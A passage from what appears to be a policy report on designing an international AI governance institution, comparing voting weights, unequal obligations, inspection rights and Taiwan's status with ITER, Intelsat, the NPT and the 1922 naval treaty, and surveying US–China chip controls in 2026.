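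A list of subjects that require unanimity protects them. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires all seven members to agree on the director-general, the total budget, the division of costs, new members and amendments. On everything else, including the annual budget, senior appointments and the rules on intellectual property, the council seeks consensus and holds a weighted vote only if that fails. A member can therefore block an increase in the total budget, but it has no automatic power to cut off the staff's funding each year, as the United States or China could under MIRI's November draft.

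ITER is encouraging evidence that both powers will accept small weights for routine business if large questions need their consent. But the agreement requires little of them. It does not limit their own fusion programmes, and ITER's members expect to publish their results. If an AI institution restricted national laboratories, both powers would see many more questions as too important to be outvoted on.

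### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The most detailed proposal for weighted votes in AI comes from the research group Forethought, which presents its numbers as guesses meant to make the idea concrete. Several governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They would hire one or more companies to build it, and would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave permission.

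Nine countries would found the institution. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The chip industry depends on the other four, which are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, but Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. Taiwan is not a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely.

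Votes follow *equity*, the share of the project that each member has paid for. The United States gets 52 per cent, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is reserved for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies get no votes. Forethought does not specify who would vote the reserved 10 per cent, so we first assume that the countries holding those shares vote them and that no company buys any equity.

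Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has alone, so the other members' 48 per cent has no effect unless Washington is undecided. Some of these decisions could matter a great deal. For example, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and the project could change that threshold. The draft treaty does not list this change as a major decision, so on a plain reading the United States by itself could tighten or loosen the limit on Chinese developers.

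Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include which company builds the AI, what values and constraints it has, when to deploy it, how to enforce the rules and how to amend the treaty. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders have 15, which brings the group to 67 per cent. Everyone else has at most 33 per cent, just short of the third required to block. The founders can therefore outvote the rest of the world for as long as they stay united.

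Even if China bought all 23 per cent, it could not stop a major decision alone. It would need over 10.3 more percentage points, slightly more than all the reserved shares, so at least one founder would have to side with it. The shares would also cost China $230 billion if the project raised a trillion dollars, which is what Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade.

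Major decisions must also pass a second test. Two thirds of the founders must agree, and each counts equally whatever it has paid, so six of the nine have to approve and any four can block. This gives New Zealand a formal power that China could not buy. It also means the United States and China could not settle major decisions between themselves, because their 75 per cent of the votes would easily pass the first test but they would need five of America's allies to pass the second. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the founders' test, so Washington and Beijing could together choose the values of the project's AI over the objections of every other member.

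The balance of power depends on which shares carry votes. If the reserved shares carried none, only 90 points would count. The United States, with 52, would need just 8 more for two thirds, and China's 23 would be 25.6 per cent of the total, still too little to block. Shares sold to companies would also lose their votes, which would help the United States further. Once companies had bought 12 points, 78 voting points would be left, and the United States would hold exactly two thirds of them. It could then pass the first test alone, and the founders' test would be the only restraint on it.

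Forethought doubts that votes alone would restrain a country that hosts half of the project's data centres. It would therefore give the leaders of all nine founders access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. These measures would make American promises to the allies more credible, but they would not include China.

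The voting system offers the United States generous terms for joining, since it would control most decisions and could block the rest. China would get a return on its investment and a seat from which it could observe decisions, but the United States would hold the majority. In exchange, China would have to stop its own frontier training, so any reason to join would have to come from benefits other than votes.

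### The original Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes its model from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The paper traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. One answer was a satellite network that reached every continent. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own system, but most of its traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. Kennedy's government wanted to win those countries over, so in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations.

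The United States negotiated with western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia rather than through the UN, because it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks. The governments signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after Congress acted.

Votes were weighted by each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and the estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The United States received about 61 per cent of the votes, western Europe about 30 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5 per cent together. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent together, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore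 could not fall below 0.83 × 61, or 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 per cent, but the minimum would then have been slightly below half, and the United States would not have had a guaranteed majority.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so at least one European government had to agree. For certain urgent matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not reached a decision after 60 days, so Europe could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice the members made most decisions without a vote. Under Forethought's AGI proposal, the United States would need another 14.7 points, or about 31 per cent of the other members' votes, compared with 32 per cent in 1964.

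America's allies accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough and that only the United States could launch the satellites. Membership gave them access to the technical data, a return on their investment, and contracts for their companies when those companies were competitive on price and quality. They also negotiated as a bloc and got better terms than they could have won separately.

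Above all, they got the United States to commit, in the interim agreements, to negotiating permanent terms in which every member would have a say. Both sides expected European technology to improve in the meantime. The Americans accepted that their position would weaken later because they cared most about the first decisions, especially the choice of satellite. They got the high-orbit satellites they wanted, which needed simpler ground stations and suited poorer countries better than AT&T's design.

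The United States kept its promise. Negotiations began in 1969, the year the system first covered the whole world, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell further, to about a quarter in the 1980s.

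The new rules also weakened the American veto. Important decisions on the board of governors needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could have blocked them alone. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their voting weights. The United States therefore now needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat until 1991, the year it collapsed. It could manage without Intelsat because it had its own rockets and satellites and most of its long-distance communications were domestic. The terms for latecomers also gave it little reason to join, since it would have had to share 17 per cent of the votes with all the other new members. In 1968 it and its allies proposed a competing organisation, Intersputnik. Nine states signed the founding agreement in Moscow in November 1971: the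 Soviet Union, Cuba, Mongolia and six countries in eastern Europe. Each had one vote, in deliberate contrast to Intelsat's weighted voting, although the Soviet Union supplied the satellites and had little need for a larger share. Intersputnik stayed small, while Intelsat had about eighty members by 1973.

The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat in 1977. It was ineligible at first because only members of the UN's telecommunications agency could join, and Taiwan's government represented China there until 1972. By 1977, Beijing had begun to repair its relations with Washington. It also had no international satellite system to give up, and its small share of traffic gave it few votes.

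This history is good evidence that a leading state can attract allies with an unequal vote, particularly if it offers them technology and a date for renegotiation, but it is poor evidence that the same terms would attract a rival. China in 2026 resembles the Soviet Union of 1964 more than the China of 1977, because it has its own laboratories and models and an organisation for its partners. Intelsat also succeeded without the Soviet Union because it did not need to restrict Soviet satellites, whereas an institution meant to prevent an AI race would fail if the main competitor stayed outside and kept training models.

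Even the lesson about allies may not fully apply. The United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips, so its partners have more bargaining power than they did in 1964 and could hold out for better terms. But they would also risk more by relying on a promise to renegotiate. Forethought's AGI treaty would be temporary too, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 the Europeans expected to be stronger at the second negotiation. A country that controlled the first AGI might be so much stronger by then that it would not need to make concessions. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it would affect China even more than the allies.

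### Giving both powers a blocking share

A design meant to include both the United States and China would have to give each a blocking share of the votes. Lowering the majority required for major decisions increases the share each needs to block them, which leaves fewer votes for other members.

| Majority required | Each power needs more than | All other members together have less than | Further votes the two powers need to pass a decision |
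|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | None |
| Two thirds | 33.3 per cent | 33.3 per cent | None |
| 75 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | Almost 25 points |
| 85 per cent | 15 per cent | 70 per cent | Almost 55 points |

With a threshold of two thirds or below, the two powers could make major decisions without any other member. A threshold of 75 per cent is the lowest in the table that would give other members any influence over those decisions. Even then, the two powers would have more than half of the votes and could pass all routine business together. At 85 per cent they could not, but Leech's criticism of the IMF would apply, and small groups of other members could block decisions too.

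Forethought's proposal could accommodate China with relatively few changes. If China bought the whole 23 per cent and the threshold for major decisions rose from two thirds to 78 per cent, China could block them. The United States would keep its 52 per cent and its control of routine matters, but it would need 26 more points for a major decision instead of 14.7. The treaty would also have to classify a change in the training limit as a major decision so that China's veto covered the rule it cared about most. American negotiators might well refuse these terms, because they could no longer make major decisions with their allies alone.

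Two rivals can hold equal shares in an institution, as China and Japan do in a $240 billion currency pool that east Asian governments set up after the financial crises of 1997 and 2008. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) shows that Japan pledges $76.8 billion, and China and Hong Kong together pledge the same amount. Each side has 28.41 per cent of the votes, as do the southeast Asian members combined, and South Korea has the remaining 14.77 per cent. In return for having fewer votes, the smaller countries can borrow more relative to what they pledge. Indonesia may borrow two and a half times its pledge, while Japan may borrow only half. The pool is a more useful precedent than the IMF for a deal between rivals, but it demands less of its members than an AI institution would. They seldom expect to hand over the money they pledge, and none had borrowed from the pool in its first fifteen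 years.

The governments would also have to agree on what the votes should measure. Three plausible measures produce very different results.

| Votes follow | United States | China | Others | Who can block alone at 75 per cent? | Who can block alone at 85 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI compute, 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | United States | United States |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 55 | 33 | 12 | Both | Both |
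| World output, 2024 | About 26 | About 18 | About 56 | United States | Both |

Compute would be the natural choice for an institution that inspects data centres, but the United States could then pass any decision that required 75 per cent of the votes, and China would fall just short of a veto over decisions that required 85 per cent. Counting models would suit China better, but a company could raise the count by releasing several small models instead of one large one. Economic output is harder to manipulate and would give other countries more than half of the votes, but it has little to do with who can build dangerous AI.

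Votes tied to compute would also reward members for buying more chips, which could speed up the race the institution was meant to slow. But they would discourage governments from hiding data centres, because a government could claim votes only for machines that it had declared and inspectors had counted. A cap like Intelsat's 40 per cent would reduce the incentive to build more, at least for a country that had reached it.

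The simplest solution is probably for the two powers to negotiate fixed and equal shares, as China and Japan did, and to set a date for revising them. The United States would object that it contributes far more capability than China. China would reply that its share of the world's compute is low partly because of American export controls. Equal shares would also require the United States to give up the kind of majority it held in Intelsat and would hold in Forethought's project. It might do so in exchange for a credible check on Chinese laboratories, but it is unlikely to do so for a share of the votes alone.

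Other members might also object. Forethought associates weighted voting with easier recruitment of powerful states, but also with lower compliance and a greater risk that those states exploit weaker ones. Requiring decisions to win the support of enough members by number as well as by weight, as in the AIIB, would give smaller states some protection. Intelsat's rule, under which all but three governors could prevail regardless of the voting weight against them, would protect smaller states more. However, it would also allow the United States or China to be outvoted if its rival and most other members combined against it.

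Requiring different majorities for different decisions would solve part of the inspection problem that a two-member council creates. Suppose that the United States and China each had 26 per cent of the votes and the other members had 48. New limits on training would need 75 per cent, so either power could block them. A challenge inspection would need only a simple majority. If the United States wanted to inspect a site in China, the two powers' votes would cancel out, and the inspection would need more than half of the remaining votes. China could avoid inspectors only by persuading other governments that the request was unreasonable, and the same would apply to the United States when China made a request.

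## Unequal obligations, inspection rights and the status of Taiwan

Voting rules determine who controls an institution's later decisions, while other special terms apply from the first day. These terms can give a powerful state fewer obligations than other members or more access to information. The best-known example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which allows some members to have nuclear weapons and prohibits the rest from having them.

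### Two classes of state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire them, and they accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.

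In return, Article IV promises every member access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all of them, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check progress. Adding a deadline would require an amendment, which any one of the five can block.

Despite this privilege, China stayed outside the NPT for 24 years and joined only in 1992, the same year as France. It could keep its weapons whether it joined or not, so the exemption gave it no reason to join.

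The five were also exempt from compulsory inspection. This worried industrial countries without nuclear weapons, whose companies would have to open their plants to inspectors while American and British competitors did not. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, explains that all five eventually volunteered some civilian sites to ease that concern. According to the IAEA, each government lists the facilities it is offering and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The American list includes more than 250 commercial facilities. The NRC, the American regulator, reports that the IAEA selected and inspected thirteen of them between 1980 and 2005. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, only three facilities in China and one in the United States were under safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2021.

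The IAEA has little reason to inspect more than these countries volunteer, since they may lawfully build nuclear weapons anyway. Voluntary offers would not be enough for an AI institution, because each power would offer only the data centres it was happy to show and could train dangerous models in the others.

India refused to join the NPT. After it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). Singh, whose country had two nuclear-armed neighbours, complained that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. The essay's abstract calls the system discriminatory because it approved the five countries' weapons while preaching disarmament to the rest.

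Members of the treaty have similar complaints. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the draft conclusions grew weaker, with the fourth version no longer saying that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, afterwards warned the five not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the five neglected their own.

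Resentment was only one reason for the failure. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the lack of new disarmament steps to the five nuclear-weapon states, but the failure to agree on even a modest text to a dispute over references to Iran. Russia alone blocked the outcome in 2022. This time, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the five were divided among themselves.

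The treaty has still lasted for more than half a century and has 191 members. Only four countries outside it have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which left. Most members stay because they benefit from their neighbours' restraint, even if they find the terms unfair. An institution can therefore last with two classes of member. But the NPT was designed to stop weapons from spreading to more countries, whereas the greatest danger from frontier AI comes from the countries that already lead. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would not address that danger. If negotiators announced a qualifying date for the exemption in advance, other governments would also have a reason to speed up their AI development.

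### The naval ratio of 1922

Negotiators could instead set different limits for the two powers. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy did this for battleship tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The Americans and the British could each have 525,000 tons, the Japanese 315,000, and the French and Italians 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

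Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. American codebreakers had read a telegram showing that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent, its minimum share in the terms of the participation condition, so the American negotiators knew they could hold out for that figure.

Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, had several reasons to accept the 5:3 ratio. Tadashi Nakatani of Teikyo University writes that Kato silenced protests from his officers by stressing the importance of good relations with the United States and the health of Japan's finances. Kato also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States had the industry to outbuild Japan easily, so the ratio was probably better than Japan could have expected from an unlimited race.

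He also obtained compensation in Article XIX, which stopped the three powers from adding fortifications to many of their Pacific islands. This made it hard for the American and British fleets to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Japan emerged dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, expected Congress to refuse money for large bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway, so he gave up little.

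The bargain held for about fourteen years. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers each country could build, so competition moved to smaller ships. When the powers met in London in 1930 to limit those too, dissenters in the Japanese navy began to challenge the system. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its statement rejected the "inferior ratio" and asked for a "common upper limit" for all the powers. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed because they were convinced they could win a new naval race.

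China might likewise accept a smaller limit if it feared losing an open race and got something valuable in exchange. But a ratio would have to be based on some measure of strength, and different measures give different ratios. By the United Nations panel's count of notable models, the American lead in 2025 was almost exactly 5:3, but in known compute it was 5:1. If the United States kept its 2025 compute and agreed to a ratio of 5:3, China could triple its own. If the two countries froze their present shares of compute, China would have a far worse ratio than the one Japan came to resent.

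China also has less reason than Japan had to accept a low ratio. Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the American frontier with much less compute, so Beijing may doubt that the American advantage in chips will decide the race. If it did accept a ratio, it would want an equivalent of Article XIX's ban on building forts, perhaps an American promise not to use AI to attack Chinese networks. That promise would be much harder to check. A limit that rose over ten years from China's present share towards equality would give Beijing more reason to stay than a fixed one, but American negotiators would be promising to give up a lead they hope to extend.

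### How equal limits can preserve an American lead

MIRI's November draft sets no ratio. Its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP applies to every member, including the United States and China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The plan could be worse for China than this suggests.

First, companies could keep running the models they had already trained, even those far above the limit, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. American companies would therefore keep the strongest existing models, and Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them.

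The draft also leaves each country's existing chips in place, under monitoring. The two-member council may cap the yearly production of AI chips at a level that covers replacements and modest growth. If each country mainly replaced what it had, the United States would still have about five times as much compute as China. This gap would matter more because chips are used both to train models and to run finished ones, which companies increasingly use for research.

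Finally, members would have to restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, and sales of chip-making machines would need the council's consensus. China's chipmakers are well behind Taiwan's TSMC, and these rules could stop them from catching up. The United States could veto every sale of advanced machines to China, and while China could also veto sales to American factories, the United States and its partners already have better factories than China does.

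A Chinese negotiator could reasonably say that this freezes the American lead. An American negotiator could answer that the United States would be giving up the chance to extend it.

### Joint approval of training runs

The draft also gives the two powers a right that no other member has. Suppose a French university wants to train a language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is a small project by commercial standards. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do it in roughly five weeks. The university needs permission because the run falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

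France must first report the training run to the coalition's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training begins, and either may demand changes. The technical body may later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It may also exempt fields it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption.

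Either power could abuse this right to hold back foreign competitors. The two would have some protection from each other, since if American inspectors unfairly blocked Chinese projects, Chinese inspectors could block American ones in return. Third countries such as France would have no such protection, because their officials would have no say over American or Chinese runs. A better rule for these countries would require inspectors to give a technical reason for refusing permission, and would let the technical body overrule the refusal if the reason was weak.

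The arrangement has a strong rationale for the two powers, because neither president is likely to trust national security to an international agency that the rival helps to run. Under the draft, each power would therefore check compliance for itself by comparing the technical body's unfiltered data with findings from its own satellites and spies. American and Chinese officials would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in organisations at high risk of doing forbidden work.

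Washington and Moscow used similar methods in the Cold War. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side post inspectors outside certain missile factories for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Both sides trusted these checks because their own people carried them out.

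However, parallel checking cannot settle a disagreement. If American analysts concluded that a Chinese data centre was being used for a secret training run and Chinese analysts denied it, the two-member council would deadlock.

### What each power would reveal

The main risk to the United States would be that China learns its methods. Chinese inspectors would read the code for every American run above 10²² FLOP, and the draft's ban on removing data would not stop a good engineer from remembering a new technique. American companies could protect a secret technique by not using it in monitored runs, but they would lose its benefits there. While the agreement lasted, stolen methods would be of limited use, because nobody could lawfully apply them to a larger model. If the agreement collapsed, those methods could help China reach the frontier sooner.

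China would have different things to hide. An inventory of its chips would show how many it had obtained despite American export controls and how good its domestically made chips had become. Its training data might confirm American accusations that Chinese companies copy the outputs of American models. China would also lose more than the United States from openness, since American companies already publish the locations of many of their largest data centres.

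Within 120 days, members, including the United States and China, would have to move all clusters larger than sixteen H100s into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days. The register would also be a list of potential military targets. Scher and colleagues note that concentrating chips makes them easier to watch and disable. They regard this as an advantage because the threat of attack would deter cheating, but military officers responsible for defending the facilities would probably disagree.

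The most sensitive sites pose the hardest problem. The draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, which would rely more on automatic equipment and give foreigners less access. Neither power would be likely to sign without that exception, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose one of these sites to do it.

Designers can reduce these risks by collecting less information. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could check that a data centre has only slow cables without reading its code. Devices built into the chips might eventually report how the chips are used automatically. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good devices would take two to five years to develop, and inspectors would need to be on site until then.

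The two countries could develop verification tools together. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research could help a rival catch up, reveal military secrets or let the rival plant hidden flaws in shared systems, but they conclude that verification methods may be among the safest subjects. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Working together on a camera or a cable tester could likewise reveal less than a shared study of a frontier model.

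### Three possible bargains

The older treaties suggest three possible bargains for dividing the burden. The table gives each country's compute as a percentage of the known world total in 2025. The first two bargains limit total compute rather than the size of a single training run.

| Bargain | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | Who would resist most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings, set at China's level | Falls from 75 to 15 | Stays at 15 | United States |
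| Proportional ceilings, with both cut by half | Falls from 75 to 37.5 | Falls from 15 to 7.5 | China |
| Exemption for existing leaders | Stays at 75, free to grow | Stays at 15, free to grow | Other members |

Japan demanded equal naval ceilings in 1934, and equal ceilings on chips would suit China best. If the ceiling were set at China's level, the United States would have to switch off four fifths of its chips. If it were set at the American level, the United States could keep the chips it had but not add more, while China could expand fivefold. Washington would object to both, but more strongly to the first.

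China would object to proportional ceilings because they would make a temporary gap permanent. It would also say that American export controls had helped create the gap, so the United States would be benefiting twice from the same restrictions. American negotiators would reply that each side would give up the same fraction of what it had. That is true, but a country left with 7.5 points might fall below what it needed to compete at all, while one left with 37.5 would not.

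An exemption for both leaders would be the easiest bargain for the two governments to accept, but also the least useful. It would not reduce their fear of each other, and reducing that fear is the main reason to have an agreement. They would also argue about who counted as a leader. A threshold based on the largest training runs could leave China out of the exemption, just as the NPT would have denied it nuclear-weapon-state status if the qualifying date had been three years earlier.

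An equal limit on the size of training runs is the most promising starting point, because both powers could defend it at home as fair and inspectors could check it without agreeing on each country's total strength. The limit would satisfy China only if Chinese chipmakers had some way to catch up. The United States would then want inspections good enough to show that China was using the extra chips for permitted work.

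### Taiwan

None of these limits would work without Taiwan's cooperation. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, mostly on the island, so inspectors need access to its factories to count new chips. But Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and objects to its joining organisations of states. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan's government, though American law commits it to providing the island with defensive weapons.

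Scher and colleagues propose copying the way nuclear inspections work in Taiwan. At first, American officials inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites under a 1955 agreement between the two governments. In 1964 Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA signed a three-way agreement that transferred the inspections to the agency. Taiwan had to leave the IAEA in 1971, when Beijing took over China's seat at the UN, but the inspections continued. Taiwan accepted stricter ones in 1998 through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. In a 2025 report, the IAEA still mentioned the island only in a footnote, as "Taiwan, China".

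Under MIRI's version, Taiwan would not join the AI agreement but would declare that it followed the rules and would admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues say that Taiwan already does this with the NPT, which they say it has not signed, but the government in Taipei signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. This makes the precedent weaker, because Taiwan made its nuclear commitments before Beijing could object, whereas an AI agreement would need Beijing's approval from the start.

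Taiwan also could not stay outside the agreement without a special arrangement. Members would normally refuse to sell chip-making equipment to non-members, so TSMC could lose its supply of machines from ASML. China might argue that the agreement already covered Taiwan as Chinese territory, and claim the right to report on TSMC's factories itself.

Beijing would probably object that the three-way model would give the United States a formal role in what China considers a domestic matter. Taipei would have more practical worries, because China could veto sales of new equipment to TSMC and Chinese officials would have to approve medium-sized training runs in Taiwan in person. The draft also permits the use of force against forbidden AI projects, including those of non-members, so Taiwan would be accepting a treaty that China could cite as grounds for an attack. The draft prohibits annexation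 and permanent occupation, but Beijing could say that these limits do not apply to Taiwan, which it considers its own territory.

Forethought does not make Taiwan a founder of its AGI project, in the hope that China will then join. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics. The draft treaty invites "economic areas" rather than states, which avoids the question of sovereignty. China has accepted this kind of wording before. It joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later as a separate customs territory.

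Under the compromise, the Netherlands and Germany would each have a say in major decisions as founders, but Taiwan, which makes the chips, would not. Taiwan might also be unable to vote with the shares it bought, since Forethought reserves votes for countries and Beijing denies that Taiwan is one. Its government could reasonably ask why it should supply the project's chips on those terms.

American objections would come from Congress as much as from the White House. Many members of both parties support Taiwan and would oppose anything that seemed to give Beijing authority over TSMC. The United States also relies on TSMC's factories, so a Chinese veto over their equipment would let China restrict the future American chip supply.

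The least provocative arrangement might keep both American and Chinese officials out of the factories. Inspectors from other countries, employed by the technical body, could count and label finished AI chips as they left, without studying how TSMC makes them. Taiwan could accept these inspections in a letter to the head of the technical body, much as it did with the IAEA in 1998, so no government would have to sign a treaty with Taiwan. Washington and Beijing would both receive the count. Taiwan would still have no vote on the rules, and would probably want members to promise in writing never to use force against a factory that had passed inspection.

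## Chips, markets and shared benefits as inducements

Material rewards can raise the value of joining an AI institution, and penalties can lower the value of staying out, which are the two sides of the participation condition. It is uncertain how much China would value access to advanced chips as a reward. American law restricts which ones it can buy, but in 2026 Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of American chips that Washington was willing to allow into China.

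### American chip controls in late 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has blocked exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials now review these applications case by case. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely.

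The change covers only chips for use in China and Macau. By default, officials still refuse licences for more powerful chips and for H200s bound for a Chinese company's data centre abroad. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements to advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and to data centres that want to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary saw an unusually high risk of chips being passed on from those five countries. Ng reported that Trump and Xi met on 19 November and left the dispute unresolved.

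China also restricts this trade. In August it admitted a limited number of H200s but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

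Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter but planned no more deliveries, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason for the halt.

### How far China has replaced American chips

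*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) gives an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent, shipping 678,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres while Huawei shipped 572,000. Four smaller Chinese makers together had another 19 per cent.

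Counting chips exaggerates how much China has caught up, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that one Nvidia Blackwell chip, which China cannot legally buy, matches between 4.5 and 5.1 of Huawei's newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor.

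The gap may even be growing. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. The Council wants to keep the export controls, which gives it a reason to stress China's weakness, but its figure for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's. Chinese software is also a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

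American chips would still be very valuable to Chinese laboratories. Beijing seems to value them less than Chinese companies do, because Washington could use the threat of stopping deliveries as leverage. If China's chip industry keeps growing, the offer of American chips will eventually lose its value to the companies too, but probably not before 2028.

### What China can withhold

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. In October it announced controls on five more and extended its rules to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as American chip controls cover products made abroad.

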